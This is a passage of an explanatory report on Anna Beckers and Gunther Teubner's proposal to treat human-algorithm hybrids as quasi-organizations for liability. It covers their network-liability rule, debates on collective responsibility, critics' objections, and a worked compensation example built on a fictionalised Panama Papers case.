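# Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner on human-algorithm hybrids as quasi-organizations

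## What problem do Beckers and Teubner want to solve?

Liability law is the part of private law that determines who pays when one person or company harms another. The injured party usually has to show that somebody acted wrongly, such as a careless driver, a negligent adviser or a firm that sold a defective product. This becomes difficult when software takes part in decisions, and perhaps most difficult when people and software share a task so closely that nobody can tell afterwards whose decision caused the harm. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) ask whether such a combination, which they call a human-algorithm hybrid or human-algorithm association, should itself count as the one that acted. A "quasi-organization" is a hybrid that acts as a unit, like an organization, but has no formal legal existence.

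Anna Beckers has held the chair of Private Law and Social Theory at Maastricht since September 2023, according to Maastricht University's *Anna Beckers (A.)*. Gunther Teubner is an emeritus professor in Frankfurt, where he held the chair of private law and legal sociology from 1998 to 2009, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Curriculum vitae*. Both draw on systems theory, the sociology of Niklas Luhmann, in which society consists of communications, not people. This makes it easier for them than for most lawyers to regard something other than a human being as an actor.

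The article was published in the *Journal of Law and Society*, online on 1 March 2023 and in the issue of 15 March. According to its abstract, models of individual accountability fail once people see a human-algorithm association as a collective actor, meaning a group whose actions they attribute to the group itself and not only to its members. Four questions follow. How should one theorize the encounter between humans and algorithms? Does the combination form a collective? Can one attribute actions to it, as one does to a person? And should accountability be centralized, so that roughly one body answers for everything, or distributed among the parties behind the hybrid?

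The abstract ends with the questions and does not answer them. The reasoning and rules described below come from Beckers and Teubner's companion works, chiefly *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023), an article for the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, and *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), a book in German. These works build on an earlier English book, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022), which Beckers and Teubner date to 2021.

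### The responsibility gap

Beckers and Teubner use "responsibility gap" to mean a situation in which harm occurs and current law holds nobody liable, because no person involved acted wrongly. They trace the gap to private law, where lawyers treat software as a tool and count whatever it does as the conduct of the person using it. That person is normally liable only for breaching a duty. If a company chose its system carefully, maintained it and monitored it, it has breached no duty, and the victim bears the loss. In support, they cite a decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a faulty traffic light and quote the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, who concludes that nobody ("niemand") is liable for the malfunction in such a case.

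Beckers and Teubner acknowledge that product liability still applies, so a manufacturer may have to pay for faults in programming, production or monitoring. But they argue that considerable gaps remain, because an autonomous system can make a harmful decision that no programmer could have foreseen or explained.

Beckers and Teubner worry about incentives as well as victims. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, they take up the philosopher Christian List's warning that firms could escape liability for high-risk decisions by delegating them to AI systems. In a review of the book, Ochs (2025) highlights the economic argument that there will be too much harmful activity if those who cause the harm are immune from liability.

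The gap can have different causes, which Beckers and Teubner illustrate with three cases. In one, a real lawsuit, the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Ki-kan sued the broker Raffaele Costa for $23 million over K1, a trading computer that searched online sources to gauge investors' mood and predict US stock futures. K1 did well in simulations but badly in the market, and on 14 February 2018 a single stop-loss order cost Li more than $20 million. K1 clearly made the decision, but if Costa fulfilled his own duties, Li has no claim for K1's mistake alone.

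In the "flash crash" of 2010 on the US capital market, by contrast, nobody could single out one machine as responsible. One trader's false orders set off the crash, but most of the damage seems to have come from trading algorithms with very similar programs, which amplified one another as each followed its instructions.

### The Panama Papers example

An international consortium of journalists is investigating illegal tax practices. It has too many complicated leaked documents for people to work through unaided. Software marks the documents, sorts them into categories and selects the relevant ones, and the journalists work closely with it, reviewing what it has prepared. Beckers and Teubner describe the case more fully in a chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft*, edited by Heinlein and Huchler (2024). In that version, algorithms that rank and filter the news also affect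 how the published story spreads.

Suppose the investigation accuses a person or company that had no part in the scheme. The software ran as its makers intended. The journalists checked its output with the care the law requires and did not know the accusation was false. The error may lie in the software's selection, in the journalists' reading of it, or in the way the two worked together, and nobody can tell which. Beckers and Teubner think the innocent party then has no claim against anyone, because current law has no rule on the liability of a human-machine association. They use the term "association risk" for the danger that a hybrid does harm that nobody can trace to any single member's decision.

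The Panama Papers leak was real, but Beckers and Teubner invented the legal case. They say in a footnote that it is fictitious and based on public information about the investigation, although they describe it in the main text as a real-life case, "partly amended". The example therefore illustrates a kind of harm that the rules could fail to cover, but it isn't evidence that such harm has happened or happens often.

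The two tellings also differ in a way that matters for the whole proposal. Identifying a single wrongful act is "not possible" in the Yale article but only difficult ("schwierig") in the German chapter. If it is only difficult, better record-keeping or a duty to disclose logs might let a court find the mistake, and an ordinary claim against an ordinary defendant would be enough. A new kind of actor looks necessary only if there are cases with no individual mistake to find. The example assumes such a case but doesn't show that one exists.

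Besides newsrooms, another candidate is a company's board of directors with an algorithm as a voting member. García-Micó (2023) gives this example in a review of *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*.

### From machine behaviour to liability rule

To sort such different cases, Beckers and Teubner start from a typology that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019. Individual machine behaviour is what a single algorithm does because of its own code or design. Hybrid behaviour arises where human and machine actions are tightly coupled. Collective behaviour is the interplay of many algorithms with no people in between. Despite their name, the "digital collective actors" in the subtitle of the 2023 article belong to the hybrid type, not the collective type.

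Beckers and Teubner reject the simple approach of attaching a liability rule directly to each type, which they see as a technology-determinist short circuit. A program's technical properties do not determine whether it is a tool, an agent or a member of a team, because that depends on how people treat it in use. The same document classifier might be a search aid for an archivist and something closer to a colleague in a newsroom.

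Beckers and Teubner therefore place the socio-digital institution between technology and law. It is a settled set of social expectations about how algorithms behave in a certain kind of use. These expectations count as an institution once people can presume that others share them. In their chapter for Heinlein and Huchler, Beckers and Teubner add that this presumption can hold even where opinions vary widely. The concept is useful to lawyers because social and legal norms both have an if-then form, so a court can turn an existing social expectation into a legal rule. Each institution also brings its own risk, and Beckers and Teubner design the liability rule to address it.

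Applied to the journalists, the chain begins with the dense interaction of people and software. Those who deal with the investigation come to treat its findings as the work of the whole, the association risk appears, and the matching rule attributes the wrong to the hybrid. The 2021 book already contained all three regimes:

| Machine behaviour | Socio-digital institution | Risk | Liability regime | Who pays |
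|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Digital assistance: a user delegates a task to one software agent | The agent decides autonomously | Vicarious liability, as for a human assistant's wrongful act | The user or operator |
| Hybrid | Human-algorithm association | Nobody can trace the harmful decision to one member | Network liability | The parties behind the hybrid |
| Collective | Exposure to interconnected algorithms | Opaque interaction with no identifiable actor | Compensation fund | The industry concerned |

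In English, Beckers and Teubner mostly call network liability "enterprise liability". In the Yale article, network liability applies only where the conditions of vicarious liability are not met, and the fund applies only where neither of the other two regimes does. A court therefore finds a hybrid only after it has looked for a single responsible agent and failed to find one.

Ochs, whose review is otherwise warm, objects to how Beckers and Teubner mix social theories. For interconnected algorithms, they use systems theory and place technology outside society. For hybrids, they use actor-network theory, the approach associated with Bruno Latour, which denies any boundary between the two. Ochs thinks this need not trouble lawyers, because the liability scheme seems coherent anyway. That may be too generous, because the middle link of the chain is social theory. If the two theories differ on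 whether machines belong to society, the line between a hybrid and interconnected algorithms depends partly on which theory one uses.

### Why neither one rule nor a rule for each industry

Many writers prefer a single liability rule for all AI. Some want strict liability, under which the operator pays whether or not anyone was at fault. Others would extend vicarious liability to every case, or make the algorithm an "e-person" that is liable in its own right, provided it has money. Beckers and Teubner grant that a uniform rule adapts more easily to new risks, but they object that each proposal fits some situations and fails in the rest. Strict liability makes the operator pay for risks that programmers, producers or a whole network of firms created. Vicarious liability requires an agent whose wrongful act one can identify, and in a hybrid there is none. The e-person proposal has the same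 problem, because making the newsroom's software a legal person would not help the accused company if nobody can show that the software made the error.

Beckers and Teubner concede that separate rules for each sector also have advantages. Legislators could build on experience with existing law and keep pace with particular technologies. But the list of devices could grow indefinitely, and there are already proposals for lawnmowers, kitchen appliances and surgical robots. Worse, in their view, legislators would act mainly where a technology is politically "hot" or an industry's lobby is weak. They ask why strict liability should protect people from cars while hospital patients go without protection from algorithmic errors. Their objection rests on the principle of technology neutrality, which holds that functionally equivalent technologies should carry equal legal burdens. They allow exceptions,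 but whoever wants one must give good reasons.

Their middle way classifies algorithms by how they are used. This avoids the endless list, but the classification then decides who pays, and so whom a victim should sue. In digital assistance the user alone is liable, whereas in a hybrid the producer will usually be the first to be held liable. Even sympathetic readers can classify the same algorithm differently. García-Micó places Google Autocomplete, which completes search queries, among the interconnected algorithms, so a fund would compensate the victim. Beckers and Teubner mention it as an example of digital assistance, which would make the operator liable.

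### How the article relates to the book

Beckers and Teubner were already treating hybrids as something like organizations before 2023. The fourth chapter of their 2021 book has a section called "The Organisational Analogy", and the last chapter includes a case on hybrid journalism. García-Micó confirms in a review that the book already contained both the association risk and network liability.

The follow-up came out first in German. Beckers and Teubner (2022) asked nearly the same four questions in *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen*, published in the sociological journal *Soziale Systeme* in November 2022. Later that month they gave an online lecture under the English title, with an almost identical abstract, in the University of Amsterdam's *Ecologies of Private Law Lecture Series with Anna Beckers* (2022). The *Journal of Law and Society* article followed in March 2023.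 The Yale article, from the same year, covers all three regimes again and, according to its opening note, expands on the book.

Judging by the abstracts and reviews, the *Journal of Law and Society* article narrows the focus more than it adds a new thesis. It covers only one of the three types and puts the sociological question of whether a collective exists at all ahead of the legal one. The abstract leaves open whether accountability should be centralized or distributed, although the book had already proposed network liability.

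Beckers and Teubner describe the 2024 German version of their book as heavily revised and updated, and it includes a new case on generative AI such as ChatGPT. The chapter on hybrids now opens with a section on "collective moral autonomy", the idea that a group can be responsible when its members are not. In a 2021 heading, they asked whether hybrids might become legal entities under some future law. In the corresponding 2024 heading, they present full legal status for hybrids as "our proposal", with network liability as what courts could apply in the meantime.

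## Why treat people and algorithms as one actor?

Network liability and full legal status both presuppose that a hybrid can commit a wrong of its own. Beckers and Teubner do not number their reasons for thinking so, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and algorithms work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions.
2. Their interaction produces a result that no single member decided on.
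3. Other people attribute this result to the group. The wrongly accused company complains that "the investigation" named it, not that one reporter or one program did.
4. A group can be responsible for an act when none of its members is, so the hybrid can be responsible for the false accusation.

The first three steps come mainly from sociology and the fourth from moral philosophy. Critics have mostly attacked the move from the third step to the fourth.

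### How interaction produces a result of its own

Emergence means a whole has a property its parts lack. In a traffic jam, for example, every car moves forward while the jam travels backward. Beckers and Teubner think close cooperation between people and algorithms has a similar effect, which makes a hybrid's decisions untraceable.

Emergence differs from untraceability. If a reporter misread a document and then lost her notes, nobody could trace the error, but it would still be an individual mistake. In an emergent case, even a complete record would show only reasonable steps that together led to a false accusation. The liability rule that Beckers and Teubner propose seems to cover both cases, although only the emergent one requires a new actor.

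Teubner uses double contingency, an idea from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann, to explain how the interaction becomes so dense. In double contingency, each side's conduct depends on what it expects of the other. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to step aside, but which way each should go depends on which way the other will go. A stone in the corridor doesn't pose this problem, because a person only needs to know where it is.

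Teubner (2007), in *Rights of Non-humans?*, argues that people deal with some machines as they would with another person. When people cannot work out what causes a machine's behaviour, they ask instead how it will respond to their next move. One of his examples is chess against the computer Deep Blue. A human player cannot calculate the program's replies in advance, but can make a move, see how the program responds and learn from that.

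Something similar could happen in a newsroom. A reporter who notices which documents the software tends to miss will search differently, and if the software learns from what reporters open, its next selection will change too. After some months, it would be hard to explain either the reporter's habits or the software's rankings without the other.

The relation is one-sided, since the software presumably has no expectations of the reporter, and Teubner accepts this. He compares talking to machines with prayer, in which people communicate whatever the addressee's status, and he thinks the fiction does not matter as long as the exchange continues. That may be enough for sociology, but in a liability case somebody has to pay based on the fiction, so it needs a better justification than its usefulness to reporters.

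### Who can count as an actor?

Teubner opens the lecture with the rats of Autun, which a church court put on trial in 1522 for eating the barley crop. Their lawyer argued so well on procedure that the rats won by default. More than two hundred well-recorded animal trials took place in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Since then the range of beings that the law treats as actors has shrunk, but Teubner thinks it may be growing again.

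Teubner takes his account of how something becomes an actor from Luhmann, who does not ask whether it has a mind. In Luhmann's theory, a collective actor is a series of messages, not a group of people. Some of the messages must describe the series itself, and people must attribute events to this self-description as its actions. When a bank raises its interest rates, for example, customers and competitors treat a series of memos, meetings and announcements as one act by the bank.

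A message in this sense combines information, an utterance and someone's understanding of it as an utterance. A list of flagged documents would therefore be a message once reporters read it as telling them that these documents matter.

Luhmann allowed only human beings and social systems to be actors. Bruno Latour is much less restrictive and calls a non-human thing an "actant" if it resists people's existing explanations and changes what other actors do. An actant cannot negotiate or sign a contract, but it can join an association with people who can. Latour calls these associations hybrids, and Teubner uses them to extend Luhmann's idea of the collective actor to groups that include machines.

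Teubner anticipates the objection that only the human members of a hybrid really act. He replies that the non-human members influence them so strongly that the hybrid develops preferences of its own, and that people in a hybrid act for it as managers act for a company. The second claim is harder to accept. A deadline also strongly influences reporters, but nobody thinks they act on its behalf. Contracts and company law give managers their role, while nothing comparable ties a reporter to the hybrid she forms with a document classifier.

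In 2006 Teubner mainly wanted to admit new actors, including animals and electronic agents, so that their interests would count in law and politics. By 2018, in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, he was writing about harm, including the association risk. In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary, he proposes addressing that risk by making the association itself the party to a contract. In a liability case, a court would look at the members' combined conduct. It would not have to separate their contributions, a task he considers painstaking and often arbitrary.

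In a German summary in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2019) goes further and credits the hybrid with a self-perception, its own ranking of preferences, and even social needs and political interests. A campaigning newsroom might have political interests, but it is hard to see what political interests a radiologist and the software that helps her read scans would have together. Teubner describes the ground as very uncertain and the construction as untried. He also writes that the members' actions are "almost" impossible to disentangle, which leaves open that a court could sometimes separate them.

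In their 2023 Yale article, Beckers and Teubner set fewer conditions for a hybrid. They mention an internal division of labour, pooled resources and a distribution of competences, but not social needs or political interests.

### Can a group be responsible when its members are not?

People often attribute things wrongly, so treating a hybrid as an actor does not prove that it is responsible for anything. On this point, Beckers and Teubner cite the philosophers Philip Pettit and David Copp, who both published articles on group responsibility in 2007.

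In "Responsibility Incorporated", Pettit argues that one can fairly hold an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options, and can act on that judgement. He thinks a well-organized group can meet all three conditions, because its procedures can produce judgements that differ from those of its members. In "The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis", Copp argues that a group can have a duty, or deserve blame, when no member does. Beckers and Teubner treat the journalists' false accusation as such a case.

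The voting paradox that Pettit uses shows how a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. In an example invented for this report, two journalists and an algorithm have to decide whether to run a story. They will run it only if the leaked document is authentic and names the right person. They settle each question by majority, and the algorithm's output counts as a vote.

| | Is the document authentic? | Does it name the right person? | Run the story? |
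|---|---|---|---|
| First journalist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second journalist | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithm | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes |

The group publishes the story, although only the first journalist would have published it and a direct vote would have rejected it by two to one. If they also vote on a third question, such as whether the payments were illegal, the group can publish a story that none of them would have published. This happens when each journalist answers no to a different question, so every question still passes by two to one.

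So a group's decision need not be the decision of most of its members, or of any of them. But the members can still be to blame. If the document named the wrong person, the votes would show that the first journalist and the algorithm got that question wrong. A court could ask whether the journalist was careless, and whether it was reasonable to settle such a question by majority. The error is easy to trace, although hybrids are supposed to be defined by the difficulty of tracing errors. The paradox would also arise with three journalists and no algorithm.

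Applying Pettit's view to hybrids therefore takes a further argument. In the Yale article, Beckers and Teubner make the connection in one sentence of a footnote, where they say that his work is relevant to algorithmic as well as human action. Pettit is describing groups that can notice and correct conflicts between their decisions. A newsroom hybrid could do this if the journalists acted on the group's behalf, but the more they can correct, the harder it is to say that they bore no responsibility.

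Seumas Miller rejects Copp's thesis. In "Against the Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis", published in the same journal in 2007, he argues that only individual people bear moral responsibility, and that a group is responsible only in the sense that its members are jointly responsible. On his account of joint action, people who vote share the aim that whichever option wins should be carried out, so they can't deny responsibility for the result just because they preferred another. A defender of Copp can answer that taking part in a sensible procedure is not a fault, and that every member may have an excuse that the group lacks.

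Both philosophers have trouble with hybrids. Miller has to leave the algorithm out because it cannot share moral responsibility, so the people may not be jointly responsible for the whole result. Copp needs a group that could have done better, and it is unclear what this means for a few reporters and a classifier, beyond what the reporters could have done. Beckers and Teubner could concede a good deal to Miller. They would lose the collective actor but perhaps not the payment, since people and firms would pay in the end under their scheme.

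### How much does a hybrid resemble an organization?

In the 2024 book, Beckers and Teubner describe people and algorithms as joining to form new collective actors, or quasi-organizations, with unforeseen and possibly harmful properties. How good the comparison is depends on which features of an organization one looks for:

| Feature | Typical organization | Newsroom hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Rules determine who belongs and how people join or leave | Journalists and software take part, but the position of the producer and programmers is unclear |
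| Division of labour | Roles and departments | Software sorts and selects, journalists review |
| Shared resources | Money and property of its own | Combined abilities, but usually no assets |
| Decision procedure | Votes, signing powers, a chain of command | Possibly none apart from the editor's final say |

The hybrid most clearly resembles an organization in its division of labour. The resemblance is only partial for shared resources, because the hybrid pools the software's speed and the journalists' judgement but has no bank account. This is one reason Beckers and Teubner direct the claim to the parties behind the hybrid.

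It is not entirely clear who counts as a member of the hybrid. The Yale article lists producers, programmers and traders among those who would be liable, along with the people who work within the hybrid. A programmer who has never heard of the investigation would share liability as a member but would hardly take part in deciding what to publish.

The lack of a decision procedure is the most serious difference, because Pettit's argument depends on having one. A group gets judgements of its own from a settled way of combining its members' judgements. If the editor has the final say, the decision looks like the editor's. If nobody has the final say and there is no procedure, it may be more accurate to say that the outcome happened than that the group decided it.

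García-Micó's example of a company board with an algorithm as a voting member fits much better. The board has members, votes and minutes, and the voting paradox could occur there. But a company with a board is already a legal person, so the collective actor that the argument requires already exists. Most news organizations are also legal persons already. The concept of a hybrid adds something only where people and algorithms cooperate across existing organizations, for instance when several newspapers work with a software producer, and a shared decision procedure is probably least likely there.

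### Objections from economics, law and sociology

Beckers and Teubner acknowledge that economists tend to be sceptical of collective actors. Many economists regard a firm as a "nexus of contracts", a bundle of agreements between individuals, and consider talk of the firm's own actions convenient shorthand at best. In the 2007 lecture, Teubner answers that treating an organization as a person has real effects. The organization can negotiate and trade in its own name, its internal decisions become binding, and it forms strategies that differ from those of its owners, managers and members. This is a good answer for companies, but it's weaker for a newsroom's cooperation with its software, because nobody negotiates or trades with that cooperation as such.

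The legal scholar Auer raises a different problem in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), a reply to Teubner's 2018 paper. She mainly objects to legal status for individual software agents, but also to the underlying theory of collective actors. She argues that the law need not recognize something as a legal entity just because it communicates as a collective. Otherwise it would also have to recognize ecosystems and communities of plants and animals. She points to product liability, which applies to goods that many people make together, whatever the manufacturer's legal form, without turning the manufacturer into a new kind of legal person.

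Teubner would probably not mind the comparison with ecosystems, since he wrote in the 2007 lecture that trees "do have standing". But Auer's main point seems right, and Teubner's earlier argument supports it. In the lecture, Teubner criticizes Latour for imagining a single collective that admits new actors, because the economy, politics and law each apply their own criteria. He notes that social movements are powerful actors in politics but have no legal personality. By the same reasoning, a newspaper's readers could treat a hybrid as an actor even if a court did not.

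The law therefore needs its own reason to treat people and algorithms as one actor, and Beckers and Teubner's reason is the responsibility gap. According to Ochs, they argue in the 2024 book that when nobody can trace the consequences to individual acts, treating the hybrid as a responsible collective actor is the only way to avoid a gap. This argument fails if another rule would close the gap equally well. Auer also questions whether the gap needs closing. In her view, most damage results from accidents in the legal sense and goes uncompensated, which she does not consider a scandal.

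Bora (2019), a sociologist of law, is much more sympathetic in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*. He finds Teubner's three forms of legal status plausible, but doubts that the law has to discover an actor every time it assigns responsibility. He compares the law's points of attribution to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing. Lawyers use a point of attribution to stop an endless search for causes, without turning the flow of communication into a collective actor. Bora is writing about interconnected algorithms, but the idea would also suit hybrids. A court could treat "the investigation" as the address for a claim without deciding whether it had acted.

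Ochs complains that Beckers and Teubner put technology outside society in one place and inside it in another, which also matters for what a hybrid is. Teubner's 2007 lecture suggests a possible answer, because there he places human beings outside the social system too, on the grounds that it consists only of communication. The two cases would then differ because people and machines communicate in a newsroom, while trading algorithms in a flash crash only affect one another and, indirectly, society.

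This makes the theory more consistent but leaves little of Latour's thinking in it. The hybrid is now the communication between people and machines, rather than an association of them. The people and firms that would have to pay are outside the hybrid, so their membership cannot be the reason for making them pay. Beckers and Teubner would have to argue instead that these parties should pay because they benefit from the hybrid and have control over it.

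### Joint agency without a collective actor

One can accept most of the first two steps and still reject the conclusion. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner 2026) also starts from Latour and from action that people and machines produce together, which it calls "co-agency". Its example is Noah, a boy with a compulsion to wash his hands. His case combines observations from two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy. Noah's family can try a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy.

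If the wristband adjusts its thresholds as it collects data, Noah's reactions change the alerts, which in turn change his behaviour. The aims of the treatment may also shift, because the family learns from the alerts which situations he finds stressful. If they then avoided those situations, the therapists would see this as a setback, because avoidance would reinforce his anxiety.

Beckers and Teubner describe this kind of dense interaction. But Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility lies in the relations among patient, family, therapists, engineers and institutions, and that one cannot assign it to any discrete actor, human or digital. They would presumably see a hybrid with its own responsibilities as one more discrete actor. They propose seven guidelines instead of naming a party to sue. These include keeping the design open to revision, continuously validating the data and models,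 and making sure that patients and therapists can still decide without the device.

Their approach may be better at preventing harm, because it draws attention to choices people make long before anything goes wrong. It also does not require anyone to say where the hybrid begins and ends. But Kropp and Renner warn that when responsibility is distributed, everyone involved may assume that somebody else will take care of the problem, and guidelines alone may not overcome this.

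Kropp and Renner also concede that people, never the AI, authorize its introduction. The decisive moment, they say, is when an organization decides to build the AI into existing responsibilities. That decision can be traced to an identifiable party, such as the clinic that chose the wristband. But they do not claim to settle how to organize responsibility. If the clinic had chosen and supervised the device carefully, a family whose child was harmed would still not know whom to sue.

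## Who would pay when a hybrid causes harm?

A hybrid has no money of its own, so blaming it does not compensate anyone. Beckers and Teubner therefore divide network liability into two steps. A court first attributes the wrongful act to the hybrid as a whole, so it does not have to work out what each person and algorithm contributed. It then passes the cost to the parties behind the hybrid, because they built the network, profit from it and control it, if only indirectly. Each party ultimately pays its network share, which depends on its economic benefit from the hybrid and its control over it.

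### The conditions for a claim

In their Yale article, Beckers and Teubner set out the rule almost like a draft statute. Where vicarious liability does not apply, the injured party has a claim under these conditions:

1. People and machines cooperated.
2. An unlawful decision came out of the cooperation.
3. Their activities were densely intertwined.
4. For that reason, nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm.
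5. Nobody can establish a causal link between the individual actions and the damage.
6. There is proof that the collective decision caused the damage.

The fifth and sixth conditions are easy to confuse. Suppose the wrongly accused company loses a large customer after the story appears. It would have to show that the customer left because of the story and not, say, because of the company's prices, but it would not have to show whether the error arose in the software's selection or in the journalists' reading.

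If the conditions are met, the producers, programmers, traders and human members of the hybrid are all liable. The injured party claims mainly against the producer, as the hub of the network, and the producer can then recover money from the others according to their network shares.

The order of the regimes may be less settled than the Yale article suggests. *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* has a section headed "No Priority for a Liability Regime", and the corresponding heading in Beckers and Teubner's 2024 book is a question, "Vorrangregeln?" (priority rules?). The order matters because a victim who cannot tell what happened inside the newsroom might have to rule out a single responsible agent before she could rely on the hybrid regime.

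### What legal status would the hybrid have?

Beckers and Teubner consider three options and prefer the middle one.

The most ambitious proposal is full legal personhood, under which the hybrid itself would hold rights, owe duties and pay damages, much as a company does. Beckers and Teubner describe this as a possible future reform that would break "completely new ground". In 2018, Teubner rejected simply giving full personhood to human-computer associations, but by 2024 he and Beckers were proposing it.

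However, personhood would not give the hybrid any money, so someone would have to supply capital or insurance. If that replaced the liability of the parties behind the hybrid, they would have a reason to supply as little as possible. The accused company could then be worse off than under network liability.

The least ambitious option needs no new law. Courts would use the purpose of the parties' contracts to interpret computer-generated declarations and to decide what the parties owe one another. If a newspaper licenses software for a joint investigation, for instance, a court might require the producer to warn it about documents the software tends to misread. This could help the newspaper in a claim against the producer, but not the accused company, which has no contract with either of them.

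Under the middle option, the algorithm has the status of a node in a network. The idea goes back to Teubner's work on business networks, in which independent firms coordinate through interrelated contracts without merging into one company. The standard example in *Networks as connected contracts* (Teubner 2011) is a credit card payment, which connects a customer, a retailer and the card's issuer. An algorithm is an odd addition to such a network because it earns and owns nothing, so somebody else has to pay its share of the compensation. Its status as a node seems to matter mainly for the first step, where its output counts as part of what the hybrid did.

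The middle option may also be closer to personhood than it looks. García-Micó reads the 2021 book as requiring the network to have limited legal capacity, presumably because a court cannot attribute a wrong to something the law does not recognize.

These options differ in how far they centralize or distribute accountability, a choice Beckers and Teubner leave open in their *Journal of Law and Society* abstract. Full personhood would be the most centralized, since one body would pay from its own assets. The contractual approach is distributed, because each party owes only its own duties. Network liability is centralized in the first step and distributed in the second. "Distributed" here refers only to the cost, whereas Kropp and Renner use it for continuing duties of care among families, therapists and engineers.

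### The models behind network liability

Beckers and Teubner model the rule on American enterprise liability and German *Gesamthandshaftung*, the joint liability of partners. They compare the network share to market-share liability. They do not explain these models in the Yale article, and each fits hybrids only partly.

García-Micó notes that market-share liability arose in the United States in the 1980s to compensate victims of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters later developed cancer, but they often couldn't find out which of the many companies selling DES had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a daughter to sue without identifying the maker if she sued companies that together had made a substantial share of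 the DES on the market. Each company would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

A company with 20 percent of the market would pay 20 percent of each successful claim. Over many claims, it would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had caused. In *Unsichtbare Cupola*, Teubner lists market-share liability and reversing the burden of proof among the devices that environmental lawyers use when they cannot trace pollution to its source. He writes that these devices still rest on causation in theory, but that in practice lawyers no longer rely on tracing causation to individuals.

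The same reasoning cannot justify the network share. Every DES manufacturer had sold the harmful drug, and the only unknown was which company's pills had harmed which daughter. In the newsroom, by assumption, no member did anything wrong, and there is no reason to think that a producer with half the benefit and control causes half the false accusations.

A better justification is enterprise liability, at least in the broad sense that a business should pay for the harm its activities typically cause, as one of its costs, because it profits from them and can make them safer. American courts have also used the term more narrowly. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court in New York let claims proceed against almost the whole American blasting-cap industry after caps of unknown make had injured children. The manufacturers had allegedly controlled the risk jointly, partly through their trade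 association. Such joint control resembles a network, although newspapers and software producers do not usually set safety standards together.

The German model deals with partnerships. Traditionally, the partners owned the firm's assets jointly. A creditor could claim against those assets or demand the whole debt from any one partner, who could then recover the others' shares from them. In 2001, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, without waiting for the legislature, that a civil-law partnership active in business has legal capacity of its own. Beckers and Teubner argue that courts could give algorithms partial legal capacity, as they have done for some human associations.

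But partners choose to go into business together. The producer of a general document classifier may not know that a newspaper uses it for investigations, so it has hardly agreed to accept responsibility for the newspaper's stories.

### The Panama Papers case in figures

Suppose a court awards the wrongly accused company 100,000 euros. Three parties contributed to the investigation: a news organization, the software's producer and a reseller that installed the software. The figures in this example are invented, and they leave out individual journalists and programmers, whom the Yale rule would also make liable.

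| Party | Share of economic benefit | Share of control | Network share | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software producer | 70% | 30% | 50% | €50,000 |
| News organization | 20% | 60% | 40% | €40,000 |
| Reseller | 10% | 10% | 10% | €10,000 |

The producer benefits most because it earns licence fees, while the investigation brings the news organization little extra income. The news organization has the most control because it decides what to publish.

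Under the Yale rule, the company would sue the producer for the full 100,000 euros. The producer would then recover 40,000 euros from the news organization and 10,000 from the reseller, leaving it with a cost of 50,000.

Beckers and Teubner give no formula for the network shares, so the table uses simple averages of benefit and control. If control counted three times as much as benefit, the news organization would bear 50,000 euros and the producer 40,000. The choice of weights would therefore determine which of them pays more.

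Suppose the reseller is bankrupt. If the producer has already paid in full, the accused company loses nothing, and German law on joint debtors would normally make the other two defendants split the missing 10,000 euros in proportion to their shares. If each defendant were liable to the company only for its own share, however, the company would receive just 90,000 euros and would have to collect it from two defendants.

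### Whom does the victim sue?

The example assumes that the producer pays first, but the versions of the proposal differ on this:

| Version | Defendant |
|---|---|
| 2021 book, in García-Micó's account | The operator with control and the highest benefit, usually the manufacturer |
| Yale article, general discussion | Every node for its own share, or the controlling company if one coordinates the network by contract |
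| Yale article, list of rules | Mainly the producer, as the hub |
| Yale article, Panama Papers case | The controlling news organization or the producer |
| 2024 book, in Ochs's account | Any member of the association, as a "one stop shop" |

Some of these differences may be matters of emphasis. *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* already has one section on concentrating external liability in a "One-Stop-Shop" and another on distributing it internally by network share. On this reading, the shares only determine what the members owe one another, and the victim need not know them. In the Yale article, though, Beckers and Teubner treat the controlling company as the only exception to liability by share. Without such a company, the victim would apparently have to sue every member separately.

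The one-stop shop is best for the victim. She can choose a defendant who is solvent and easy to reach, and the members argue about benefit and control only after she has been paid. But this approach is harsher on small members. In the example, the reseller could face a claim for 100,000 euros although its share is only 10,000, and it would bear the risk that the others cannot pay.

Suing the hub avoids this, but everyone must agree on which party is the hub. Beckers and Teubner expect the controlling company usually to be the producer, but in their newsroom case they accept that it could also be the news organization. In the example, the producer benefits more and the news organization has more control, so García-Micó's description does not identify a defendant either.

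### Who has to prove that the contributions are inseparable?

Beckers and Teubner do not say who bears the burden of proof. Claimants normally have to prove the conditions of their claim, so the accused company would have to prove that nobody can attribute the error, even though the defendants hold the software's logs and the journalists' notes.

The producer could also argue that the error is traceable after all, for instance to a journalist who misread a document. If the company then sued the journalist, she could reply that it is impossible to tell what caused the error. The company might lose both cases even though one of the two defences must be wrong.

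A court could avoid this by presuming inseparability once the company shows that people and software worked on the story together. The defendants would then have to trace the error to escape network liability, which would give them a reason to keep good records. Auer mentions rules that assign the burden of proof according to each party's sphere of control as one way to handle collective conduct, but she thinks such rules work without any new legal status.

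### What makes the decision unlawful?

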